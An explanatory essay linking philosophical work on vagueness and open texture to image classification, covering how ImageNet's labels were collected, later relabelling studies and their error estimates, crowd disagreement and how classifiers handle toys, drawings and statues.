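# Borderline and Unforeseen Cases in Machine Recognition of Objects and Faces

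## Borderline cases, open texture and how a classifier gets its labels

Machine recognition of objects and faces is a branch of computer vision in which a program takes a photograph and returns the name of a category, such as "tabby cat", or the name of a person. Most such programs learn from examples. People label a large number of photographs, and engineers adjust a model until its answers agree with those labels, then test it on photographs it was not trained on. The label that people gave a test photograph serves as its ground truth, the standard for judging the model's answer right or wrong.

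Many photographs have a ground-truth label that nobody would dispute. For others, annotators disagree, or the photograph shows something nobody had in mind when drawing up the categories, so it is unclear what the model should have answered. Philosophers and lawyers argued over such cases before image classifiers existed, and several of their distinctions also apply to image classification.

### How a supervised classifier works

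"Supervised" means only that the training examples come with labels. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, illustrates the procedure with a program that names plants. The intermediate layers of the network extract features from the image, and the last layer computes one raw score (a "logit") for each category. A formula then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the usual formula for category i is:

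pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the label that people chose. After training, the answer is normally the category with the highest probability. Nobody gives the network a definition of "oak"; it is trained only on the labelled examples, including any mistakes or compromises in their labels.

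Suppose that a classifier has just three categories, cat, dog and rabbit, and receives three photographs. The numbers here are invented.

| Photograph | Raw scores (cat, dog, rabbit) | Probabilities (cat, dog, rabbit) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat and a dog side by side, in daylight | 6.0, 5.8, 3.0 | 53.5%, 43.8%, 2.7% | cat |
| One animal at dusk, a cat or a dog | 3.0, 2.8, 0.0 | 53.5%, 43.8%, 2.7% | cat |
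| A ferret | 1.0, 0.8, −2.0 | 53.5%, 43.8%, 2.7% | cat |

The probabilities are the same because the formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Yet "cat" is a true but incomplete answer for the cat and dog, a guess for the animal at dusk, and false for the ferret. Someone who sees the answer, or even the probabilities behind it, cannot tell these situations apart. Scoring adds to the problem. If the person who labelled the daylight photograph wrote "dog", the classifier is marked wrong for naming an animal that is plainly there, and for the ferret no available answer is true.

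Low raw scores would identify the ferret in this example, but the training does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to all three raw scores changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss, so nothing ties the raw scores to a fixed scale. A more promising design scores each category separately, as a yes-or-no question. The daylight photograph might then get 97% for cat and 96% for dog, the animal at dusk about 50% for each, and the ferret close to zero for everything. But a score of 50% for "dog" could come from a murky photograph of an ordinary dog or from a sharp photograph of a wolf-dog cross, about which people might disagree even with a perfect view. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the label is in doubt.

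### Why a label may be in doubt

The simplest reason is label error. An annotator in a hurry may label a photograph of a lemon "lime", and anybody who knows the two fruits will agree that the label is wrong. Another reason is that the photograph can leave out a relevant fact. A glass of clear liquid may hold water or gin, and studying the photograph won't settle which, although smelling the liquid would have. A third reason is that the category name can be ambiguous. Égré's example is "bat", which may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The two meanings are unrelated, and whoever wrote the category name can say which one they intended.

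None of these remedies removes vagueness. Measuring a man of 180 cm to the nearest millimetre does not settle whether he is tall, since his height was never in question. In Égré's model, the threshold for "tall" varies between speakers, and between occasions for the same speaker, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. On that model a man of 175 cm counts as tall with a probability of about 16%, one of 180 cm with 50% and one of 190 cm with about 98%. The 50% reflects variation in how the word is used, which makes it different from the classifier's uncertainty about the animal at dusk, although the two look similar.

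The ancient paradox of the heap depends on the same lack of a boundary. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain makes a heap. Similar reasoning applies to the objects that classifiers name. Changing one molecule never turns a chair into something else, as the pattern recognition blog 37steps observes, but removing molecules one after another would eventually leave no chair.

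Some vague words, such as "intelligent" and "good", involve more than one scale, and Égré notes that speakers must also settle which qualities count and how to weigh them. Philosophers also dispute where to draw the line between vagueness and ignorance of hidden facts. Some, including Timothy Williamson, hold that "tall" has an exact boundary that people cannot discover. Égré calls this view controversial because it assumes that there is a fact of the matter about whether someone is tall. Égré favours an account that combines open meaning with imperfect knowledge.

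Open texture is harder to recognise, because a word that has it may cause no trouble for centuries. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother". Nobody used to hesitate over the word in ordinary cases, because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine could separate the two roles, the word's established meaning could not settle which woman was the "real" mother.

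### Waismann's cat

The term "open texture" comes from Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had moved to Oxford. In a 1945 symposium paper, he attacked the theory, then popular with the Circle, that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. Suppose Waismann checks the statement "There is a cat next door" by going next door, seeing the animal, patting it and making it purr. He still hasn't verified the statement conclusively, because the creature might later grow to a gigantic size or come back to life after dying. He could then call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and the way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine which is right.

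In his other, similar examples, a substance passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation, and a friend across the room vanishes as Waismann goes to shake his hand, then reappears a few seconds later. Waismann concedes that such things do not happen, but argues that their possibility is enough to show that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions". People define gold only against the metals with which they might confuse it. Waismann exempted mathematics because, as Thornton (2023) explains in *Closing In on Open Texture*, the sides and angles of a triangle describe it completely, whereas a description of a cat can always be extended.

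Shapiro and Roberts give a more exact definition, on which a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P applies to *a*. They add that the examples often work by removing something speakers took for granted, such as cats staying roughly the same size. They also report an objection from many philosophers, who hold that the names of natural kinds, such as gold, lack open texture because science will discover where the boundaries lie.

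A set of training photographs is much like the past use of a word. A million pictures of cats of ordinary size settle how to label the next cat of ordinary size but leave the gigantic one undecided. A speaker can hesitate over the gigantic cat, while a classifier of the usual design will still return a label. Égré connects open texture with the case in which even the most probable category gets a very low probability, so that the new item seems to belong to no existing category. A low probability is at best a rough sign of open texture. A plant may get one only because the program's list lacks a species that any botanist could name. The sign can also be absent, since the invented ferret got 53.5% for "cat", which is not especially low.

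### Is open texture a kind of vagueness?

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. He called "heap" and "pink" vague because people's actual use of them fluctuates, whereas the use of an open-textured term such as "gold" may be perfectly steady. He added that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, which he described as "something like possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev (2022) defends this description in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, arguing that the possibility of vagueness is no more a type of vagueness than the possibility of error is a type of error.

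In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) argues that Waismann confuses questions of meaning with questions of knowledge, mistakenly thinks of vagueness as fluctuating use, and is wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. He recommends going back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose work Waismann drew on and who had imagined a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side, because so much depends on what one chooses to mean by "vague". The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whom Thornton quotes, counts possible borderline cases along with actual ones and says that nobody has shown the distinction to matter for the theory of law.

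The distinction between vagueness and open texture matters to anyone who writes instructions for labelling photographs. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people know how to sharpen a typical vague word. For example, they can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 m. The figure is arbitrary, but the scale is known in advance, so the instruction settles every case. With open texture, nobody knows beforehand what kind of doubt will arise, so there is no scale on which to draw a line.

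### Vehicles in the park

The best-known application of these ideas is in law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had a core of settled cases. Around that core is a "penumbra" of cases that resemble the standard one in some features and differ in others. Nobody can settle these by logic or by examining the objects, which do not come "neatly labeled", so somebody "must take the responsibility of deciding". Anyone who assigns ground truth to a photograph of a borderline object must make the same kind of decision, and the accuracy figure later reported does not show it.

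Hart first used the phrase "open texture" in his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he credited Waismann. It is doubtful that he meant the same thing by it. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, observes that Waismann wrote about extreme hypothetical circumstances, whereas Hart's problem recurs all the time because things that are a little like cars keep appearing. Bix also thinks Hart's main point was about policy: lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they should leave judges some discretion. Thornton concludes that Hart borrowed the term to describe ordinary vagueness in law. Hart wrote to Bix in 1991 that he had meant a feature of any language with general terms for classifying things, which will always meet "borderline cases calling for fresh regulation". Some of his readers credit him with the stronger claim that law has an open texture beyond that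 of its language. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that this claim is mistaken.

Thornton seems right about the examples. A roller skate is very different from a cat that rises from the dead, and a park authority could easily add a rule about roller skates. But Hart's remark about human invention producing new variants on the familiar partly raises Waismann's point, since nobody can write a rule about a machine that does not exist yet.

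Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, challenged the core rather than the penumbra. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck "in perfect working order" on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle in ordinary speech. Fuller denied that this settles whether the rule excludes it, and doubted that it even counts as a vehicle for this rule, because one cannot know what a rule covers without knowing its purpose. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, sees the deeper issue as how formal a legal system should be, that is, how closely it should follow a rule's words when they conflict with its purpose. An image classifier that labels the memorial "truck" is correct by the ordinary meaning of the word, but gives the wrong answer if the park's managers use it to decide what to tow away.

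### The comparison with values, and four questions

These questions also interest people outside computer vision because they bear on an argument about human values. Programs learned to recognise faces from examples, without anyone writing down what a face is. Some writers, among them Katja Grace, think machines could learn what people value in a similar way. Others reply that value concepts such as "cruel" or "good" have edges that no training data can show. Eliezer Yudkowsky has illustrated this worry with the example of a machine that has a smile detector as its goal. If "face" and "cat" have edges of the same sort, and machines still learn them well enough, those who make this reply need to identify some further difference between values and perceptual categories.

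The first of four questions for comparing disputed cases is whether more facts would settle the label. They would for the clear liquid in the glass, but not for the man of 180 cm, unless Williamson is right, and even then only in principle. People who label photographs usually have only the photograph, so they may report the same doubt in both kinds of case. Only someone with access to the object itself can find out which kind it was.

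Disagreement over a label is more informative when the judges are informed, because people who misread the category or could not see the object may disagree for reasons unrelated to whether the case is borderline. Égré cites an experiment by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978) in which people disagreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, about whether things such as elevators count as vehicles. One person's label for such a case is therefore weak evidence even of that person's view. Agreement does not prove a label correct either, because judges may share a convention or a mistake.

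The right label can depend on its purpose. Shapiro and Roberts remark that a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is wrong. Purpose also affects the threshold at which a probability becomes a label, which Égré says depends partly on the possible gains and losses from the decision. Someone about to eat a mushroom has ample reason to label it "poisonous" if there is a 30% chance that it is, while someone cataloguing a collection would need a higher probability.

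A written rule can still miss an unforeseen case. As an example of a repair to the park rule, Ogleznev suggests defining a vehicle as a mechanical device for transporting people or cargo that makes noise and pollutes the air. With this definition, the rule bans motor traffic and allows bicycles, as intended, but it also allows a quiet electric car with no exhaust, which nearly everybody would call a vehicle. When a definition misses a case in this way, people can rule on the new case, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, as happened with "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Shapiro and Roberts list these options and add that some open texture can remain whichever one people choose.

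## Relabelling the ImageNet validation set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers have used since 2009 to train and compare classifiers. Most use a version from 2012, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, more than a million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, 50 per category. The labels for its separate test set are not public, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, call this accuracy the most widely reported figure in visual recognition, and estimate that about 12% of the validation labels are wrong.

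Their relabelling is the latest of several since 2020. The teams worked on the same photographs but labelled many of them differently. Much of the disagreement comes from how ImageNet's builders collected the original labels.

### One question per photograph

ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into sets of synonyms, gives each set a short definition and arranges the sets from general to specific. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), they searched for photographs of each category on several search engines, in several languages, using the category's synonyms and the name of its parent category, as in "whippet dog". The query fixed the label in advance, so a photograph found by searching for whippets could enter ImageNet only as a whippet.

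Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, then checked the results. Each worker saw the definition of one category, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of photographs, and selected every photograph that contained an object of that category, whatever else it showed. The builders kept the photographs that a clear majority selected. The workers did not have to say what each photograph showed, and they did not know what the other 999 categories were.

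Tsipras and colleagues measured the effect of asking the question this way. They asked new workers the original question about 10,000 validation photographs, testing about 14 possible labels for each photograph, one at a time. For nearly 40% of the photographs, workers accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. When the team showed people the most popular labels side by side and asked for one label per object, people chose far fewer labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a school bus that ImageNet labels "passenger car", which seems plausible to someone who doesn't know that "school bus" is also on the list.

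Duplicate photographs also show how much the labels depended on the search query. *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?* (Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022) found 797 validation photographs that also appear in the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the copies always have different labels, apparently because the builders removed duplicates only within a category. A classifier that has memorised the training copy will therefore be marked wrong on the identical validation copy.

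### Tiger cats and laptops

WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". Both are ImageNet categories. In ordinary usage "tabby" covers striped, spotted and swirled coats, so a tiger cat is a kind of tabby, and a grey cat with black stripes arguably fits both definitions. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for several small wildcats of Central and South America, which have a separate WordNet entry. The searches returned some of these wildcats and many tigers.

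Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, on the training photographs in the "tiger cat" category. It classified 57.2% of them as "tabby", 23.8% as "tiger" and only 6.9% as "tiger cat". The researchers treat the 23.8% as an estimate of how many of the photographs show tigers. This seems reasonable, since OpenCLIP classified 99.2% of the photographs in the "tiger" category as "tiger".

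This category has several different problems. The tigers are mislabelled. The wildcats are there because the category's name is ambiguous. The striped house cats have a correct label, although "tabby" would be correct too. Kisel and colleagues also show a grey cat whose coat is hard to make out. Here the difficulty is a hidden fact, because anyone standing next to the cat could see whether it had stripes.

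ImageNet has separate categories for "laptop", defined as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap", and "notebook", defined as "a small compact portable computer". Notebooks were once slimmer and less powerful than laptops, but people now use the two words interchangeably. OpenCLIP labelled photographs in the "laptop" category "notebook" more often than "laptop" (44.6% against 35.8%). Kisel and colleagues see no remedy except to merge the two categories or to stop penalising models for confusing them. Examining the computer in person would not help an expert choose, because no fact about it makes one word right and the other wrong.

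Some of these overlaps don't show up in accuracy figures. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of categories that people constantly confused but models distinguished well, probably because the search engines returned different kinds of pictures for the two names. On other pairs, none of their models did much better than chance.

### How the relabellings differ

Beyer and colleagues covered the whole validation set, but they used six models to decide which photographs human raters should review. They kept the original label where all six models agreed with it, which left 24,889 photographs. Five raters judged each of these, seeing up to eight candidate labels at a time and answering yes or no if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The team then estimated each rater's reliability and combined the answers into 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. No candidate label remained for the other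 3,163.

Tsipras and colleagues asked their workers to choose one label for each distinct object from a short list. Kisel and colleagues summarise two further projects. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) relabelled 40% of the validation set, spread evenly over the categories, mainly to record when a photograph contained several objects. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), were looking for errors, so they flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions and had five Mechanical Turk workers judge each photograph.

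Vasudevan and colleagues studied the mistakes that the best classifiers still made and found that roughly half were not genuine mistakes, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026). Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabellings with one another and hired an expert to review four categories of weasel-like animals. The expert found that only one photograph in the "black-footed ferret" category showed a black-footed ferret. Volkov and colleagues then relabelled the set from scratch to produce ReImageNet. Their annotators drew and labelled a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories.

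| Relabelling | Photographs | Who chose the labels, and from what | With more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | Five crowd workers, on suspect photographs | 597 (11.0%) |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | Five raters, from the models' proposals, on 24,889 of the photographs | 7,443 (14.9%) |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Annotators looking for several objects | 3,657 (18.3%) |
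| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | Crowd workers, from a short list | 2,156 (21.6%) |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | Seven trained annotators, from all 1,000 categories | 16,666 (33.3%) |

The multi-label rate ranges from 11.0% to 33.3% even though every team drew on the same 50,000 photographs, partly because the percentages are shares of different sets of photographs. Northcutt and colleagues' 5,440 photographs are far from typical. EVA-02, one of the strongest classifiers, matches the original label on only 63% of them, compared with 91% of the whole validation set. The total behind Beyer and colleagues' 14.9% includes 25,111 photographs that kept a single label because nobody re-examined them. The rate among the re-examined photographs is 30%, but at least one model had disagreed with the label on each of these, so the true rate for the whole set is probably lower.

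The short lists also matter because Tsipras and colleagues' workers, who usually saw fewer than five labels for a photograph, could not report an object that no model had proposed. Volkov and colleagues' annotators could label anything in the 1,000 categories, and at first they were told to label every visible object. The team attributes its high rate of multi-label photographs to this early rule. About half of these photographs have exactly two labels, but 970 have six or more.

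### How far the relabellings agree

Kisel and colleagues found that only 33% of the validation images had identical labels in every study that had reviewed them. However, more than one study had reviewed only 57.2% of the images. If the 33% all come from that group, as the comparison suggests, the studies agreed on about 58% of the images on which they could have disagreed. The labels also had to match exactly, so two studies that both labelled a computer mouse would count as disagreeing if only one also labelled the desk under it. Where the studies agreed, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the images.

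Guo asked a narrower question, whether the original label is right, and compared the answers from Beyer and colleagues' relabelling with those from Volkov and colleagues' ReImageNet. The two agree for 86% of the photographs. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues. Because both relabellings find most of the labels right, they would agree on about 77% of photographs by chance. The figures also imply that only about 6% of the original labels are wrong by both standards. That 6% is the firmest part of the estimate, and the rest depends on which relabelling one accepts.

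### Where the 12% comes from

Volkov and colleagues' figure of 12% is the sum of three groups of photographs:

- 2,763 show a single ImageNet category, and the original label names a different one.
- 1,387 show several ImageNet categories, none of them the one in the original label.
- 1,886 show nothing that belongs to any of the 1,000 categories.

Together these make up 6,036 of the 50,000 photographs, or 12.1%. Guo's 11.1% is lower because it leaves out the 2% of photographs that an annotator was unsure about. No label on the list is correct for the photographs in the last group, as with the invented ferret.

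The same sum for Beyer and colleagues' labels is 3,583 + 948 + 3,163 = 7,694, or 15.4%. The figure of 3,163 is harder to interpret here. It counts the photographs for which no candidate label survived, which can happen because no category applies, the raters could not tell, or the right label was missing from the list. Kisel and colleagues describe these photographs as ambiguous. Counting them as undecided rather than wrong lowers the error rate by 6 percentage points.

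To score classifiers on photographs with several labels, Volkov and colleagues adapt a measure that Beyer and colleagues introduced. Let Lᵢ be the set of labels that the annotators gave photograph i, and let Lᵢ* be the same set with any equivalent labels added, so that a photograph labelled "laptop" also accepts "notebook". If pᵢ is the classifier's top answer, then

αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ*, and 0 otherwise

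Accuracy = (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) / n

where n is the number of photographs that have at least one valid label. For ReImageNet that is 48,114, since the 1,886 photographs without a category drop out.

One photograph in the set has the original label "computer mouse". The new annotators found eight categories in it: computer mouse, space bar, desk, hoodie, computer keyboard, mobile phone, T-shirt and window shade. A classifier that answers "desk" scores 0 on this photograph under the original label and 1 under the new ones. "Window shade" would also score 1 under the new labels, although hardly anyone would describe the picture that way. "Monitor" scores 0 under both.

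The multi-label measure is fairer but more lenient than the old one, so Volkov and colleagues warn against comparing its results with a decade of single-label figures. They also tested models on crops that each contain one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 91.4% on whole photographs and 77.8% on the crops, though cropping also removes some of the surroundings that help identify an object.

When the labels were corrected, EVA-02's accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points and that of other models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2, while chat models that accept images gained 5 to 6. Beyer and colleagues had already found a likely explanation. Photographs in the "desktop computer" category usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. The best models of 2020 matched it 71%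 of the time. They had learned in training which of several correct labels ImageNet's builders had searched for, which raises accuracy on the original labels but does not help identify what is in a picture.

### Why the definitions kept changing

Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones, so that someone labelling one terrier would have the other terriers in mind. Before labelling, an annotator looked through the photographs in each category, worked out what they showed and wrote a definition in a shared table. ImageNet's builders had started with the definitions instead. The annotators could see suggestions from models and could mark a box "not sure". The team occasionally gave several annotators the same photographs without telling them, and compared the results.

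The team had to revise its definitions during the labelling because questions in the group chat and comparisons between annotators kept turning up cases that the guidelines did not cover. It had expected its earlier analysis of ImageNet to be enough to write reliable guidelines in advance.

The photographs in a category often did not match its definition. WordNet's "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to the spike of a grain plant, but nearly all the pictures show corn. The "sunglass" category should contain lenses for starting fires with sunlight, but it contains sunglasses. Kisel and colleagues report that all the validation photographs in the "canoe" category show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no category. All 50 are errors under the definition of "canoe", but they can be counted as correct if the category is renamed "kayak". Volkov and colleagues generally preferred renaming a category to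 discarding photographs. An error rate for ImageNet therefore depends partly on such decisions, and two careful teams can report different rates even if they agree on what every photograph shows.

The annotators also asked whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. The team responded by adding marks to the boxes, including "rendition" for toys, drawings and statues and "reflection" for things seen in mirrors or water. These cases come closer to open texture than the mismatches do, though they are much less exotic than Waismann's gigantic cat. Toy guns and mirrors existed long before ImageNet, but its builders had not thought about them.

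The team also gave up its plan to label every visible object. An annotator who zoomed in on a photograph of a hot-air balloon could find a minivan and its wheels, and somebody found a T-shirt and a sock in a photograph of a fountain. Such objects were a few dozen pixels across, and people could recognise them only from context. Whether they got a label depended on how hard the annotator had looked, so two conscientious people would produce different lists. The new rule was to label whatever stands out when one first sees the picture. This rule is vague, since things stand out to different degrees and to different people, and the team accepts that some variation between annotators remains. But a person can follow it in a few seconds, whereas nobody can be sure of having found every visible object.

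Volkov and colleagues conclude that annotation on this scale cannot succeed in one pass. When they published, their annotators were still going through the photographs a second time to apply the final guidelines, and the team expected only minor changes.

### Errors, extra objects, overlaps and borderline cases

Plain errors are the easiest disputes to settle. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so the label is clearly wrong. Most of the 2,763 photographs that show one category but had the wrong label are like this, although some needed research. For example, the annotators changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

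Photographs with several objects are far more numerous. Of ReImageNet's 16,666 multi-label photographs, 15,754 have at least two boxes with different labels. The objects, such as a mouse and a desk, are usually easy to identify, but the photograph must be given a single label. Asking for the main object would not fully solve this, because in 650 of the 2,156 multi-object photographs that Tsipras and colleagues studied, most people chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label.

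In the remaining 912 multi-label photographs, several labels apply to the same object. A cardigan may also be "wool", and an agaric is always a "mushroom". These overlaps are a fault in the list of categories, and one can repair them by accepting both labels or merging them, as with laptops and notebooks. Kisel and colleagues identified 151 problematic categories and sorted them into 48 groups. Some of the categories overlap in meaning, while others include one thing that is part of another, like the space bar and the keyboard, or things that tend to appear together, like microphones and stages.

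True borderline cases are harder to find, and none of the relabellings counts them separately. The title of Vasudevan and colleagues' paper gives an example. "Dough" and "bagel" are both ImageNet categories, and there is no exact moment when a ring of dough in an oven becomes a bagel. Someone who watched the whole bake would know all the relevant facts and could still be unsure how to label a photograph taken partway through.

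Most photographs that annotators call ambiguous are hard to label because the annotator lacks information, not because the object itself is borderline. Volkov and colleagues show two pictures of people with white cream on their skin, one of whom seems to be wearing body paint at a festival and the other sunscreen on a beach. The annotators could only guess from the background, but the people in the pictures knew which it was. Likewise, the expert whom Kisel and colleagues hired marked 30% of the "mink" photographs ambiguous because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were out of sight. The raters who told Beyer and colleagues that a classifier's mistake was "undecidable" were often non-experts judging categories that only an expert could tell apart. So we can infer little about how many photographs are borderline from the 2% that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure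 about. Some of that 2% are only hard to see, and an annotator can label a borderline object, such as a half-baked bagel, without feeling unsure.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Datasets usually resolve disagreement by majority vote, which treats the minority as mistaken. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic text, summarises the case against this practice. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings, whereas random slips should average out. *Deep learning from the crowd Fundamentals of morphological galaxy classification* (2026), a paper on galaxy photographs, lists five possible causes of disagreement: annotators' errors, problems with the interface, a flawed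 annotation scheme, ambiguity, and items that are hard to see. A majority vote can be expected to help only with annotators' errors, and only if they do not all make the same ones.

The classic attempt to use disagreement is CIFAR-10H. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, took 10,000 tiny photographs, 32 pixels square, from a dataset with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They collected 511,400 judgments from 2,571 people, about 51 per photograph, and trained networks on the shares of the vote instead of a single label. The loss for a photograph was

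−(h₁ log p₁ + h₂ log p₂ + … + h₁₀ log p₁₀)

where h is the share of people who chose each category and p is the network's probability for it. If 80% of people say "cat" and 20% say "dog", this loss is lowest when the network also gives 80% and 20%. With the majority label, it would be lowest at 100% for "cat".

Training on the vote shares raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on ordinary test photographs. On photographs of related but different things, such as gazelles for the label "deer", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks were also much less confident when they were wrong. These gains are modest but would be surprising if the minority votes were pure noise.

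Peterson and colleagues chose these photographs partly because low resolution makes people disagree, and they note that people rarely err on sharp pictures of clearly distinct categories. Someone who hesitates between "deer" and "horse" over a blurred brown animal doesn't know which animal was photographed. The vote shares therefore show how much a blurry picture reveals, and are poor evidence that the category "deer" has an unclear boundary.

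Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, used the same votes to check whether models are unsure where people disagree. Eight models all gave the same answer on 83.5% of the photographs, while people were unanimous on 35.7%. On half of the photographs, the models all agreed but the people did not. Singh and Pakrashi call these cases a critical failure because the models decide confidently where humans see ambiguity.

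This conclusion seems too strong, since a single stray vote among about 51 is enough to make a photograph count as ambiguous. If people clicked the wrong button at random 2% of the time, the chance that 51 people would all give the same answer would be 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, which is almost exactly what Singh and Pakrashi observed. The real votes are not so random, because the runner-up for "deer" tends to be "horse" and the runner-up for "cat" tends to be "dog", but many of the splits may still be mistaken clicks. Guo found that the most popular human answer contradicts the official label for only 0.8% of these photographs. Singh and Pakrashi's comparison of human disagreement with each model's uncertainty is more informative. The correlations over their two datasets were between 0.24 and 0.55, which is weak to moderate.

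A large enough split in crowd votes seems to indicate that an object really is ambiguous. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares crowd votes with the judgments of three experts, who estimated the probability that an object belonged to a given category. The experts' average was around 0.75 to 0.85 for objects the crowd found clear, around 0.4 to 0.5 for those it found ambiguous, and around 0.15 to 0.3 for those it rejected.

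Disagreement between classifiers and a label can also be a sign that the label is wrong. Guo ran 66 ImageNet classifiers on the validation set and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. By ReImageNet's labels, 61% of these photographs had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Researchers often collect such photographs to build harder tests. Kisel and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers had missed many of the errors in ImageNet and tended to miss the same ones, so agreement among people can hide errors.

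The clearest example of vagueness comes from outside ImageNet. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted photographs by visibility into classes that included "perfect", "clear", "cloudy" and "obscured". The written rules distinguished "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden", which is a difference of degree. When the reference annotator had chosen "cloudy", the crowd voted "obscured" 59% of the time and "cloudy" only 21%. The reference annotator was also inconsistent, changing 54% of the exact labels when relabelling 232 photographs three months later. Coarser labels were fairly stable. Of the 161 photographs that got a visibility class both times, 94% stayed within one class of the earlier answer, and 89% stayed on the same side of a simple division into good and poor.

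## Toys, drawings and statues as members of a category

Someone who asks whether a toy gun is a gun usually knows all the relevant facts: it is plastic, it fires nothing and a child plays with it. The annotators who relabelled ImageNet repeatedly came across such objects, and sharper photographs would not have helped them. ImageNet has categories for several kinds of gun but none for toys in general, so an annotator who refused to label a toy revolver a revolver might have had no other label to give.

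Volkov and colleagues added a "rendition" mark for toys, drawings and statues, so a toy revolver keeps the label "revolver" and also gets the mark. One of their examples, a woollen cucumber, has two labels, "cucumber" and "wool". The mark applies to the box around the object and not to either label, so it does not show that the wool is real and only the cucumber is a rendition.

Every photograph in the category "triceratops" shows a rendition, because the animal died out long before cameras existed. If renditions did not count, the category would have no correct examples. According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), ImageNet's builders told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." But a photograph of a plastic triceratops complies with this instruction, which restricts only the medium of the picture.

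### How well classifiers recognise renditions

ReImageNet, the relabelled set, includes 410 single-label photographs of renditions. Volkov and colleagues compared ten models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on all 31,448 single-label photographs. The table shows the results for six of the ten models.

| Model | How it chooses a label | All single-label photographs | Renditions | Difference (points) |
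|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chat model that accepts images | 77.9% | 75.6% | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat model that accepts images | 76.0% | 74.6% | −1.3 |
| SigLIP2 | Matches images to text | 89.1% | 84.9% | −4.2 |
| DINOv3 | Finds the most similar labelled photographs | 89.0% | 81.7% | −7.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 88.8% | 79.0% | −9.8 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.5% | 87.3% | −4.2 |

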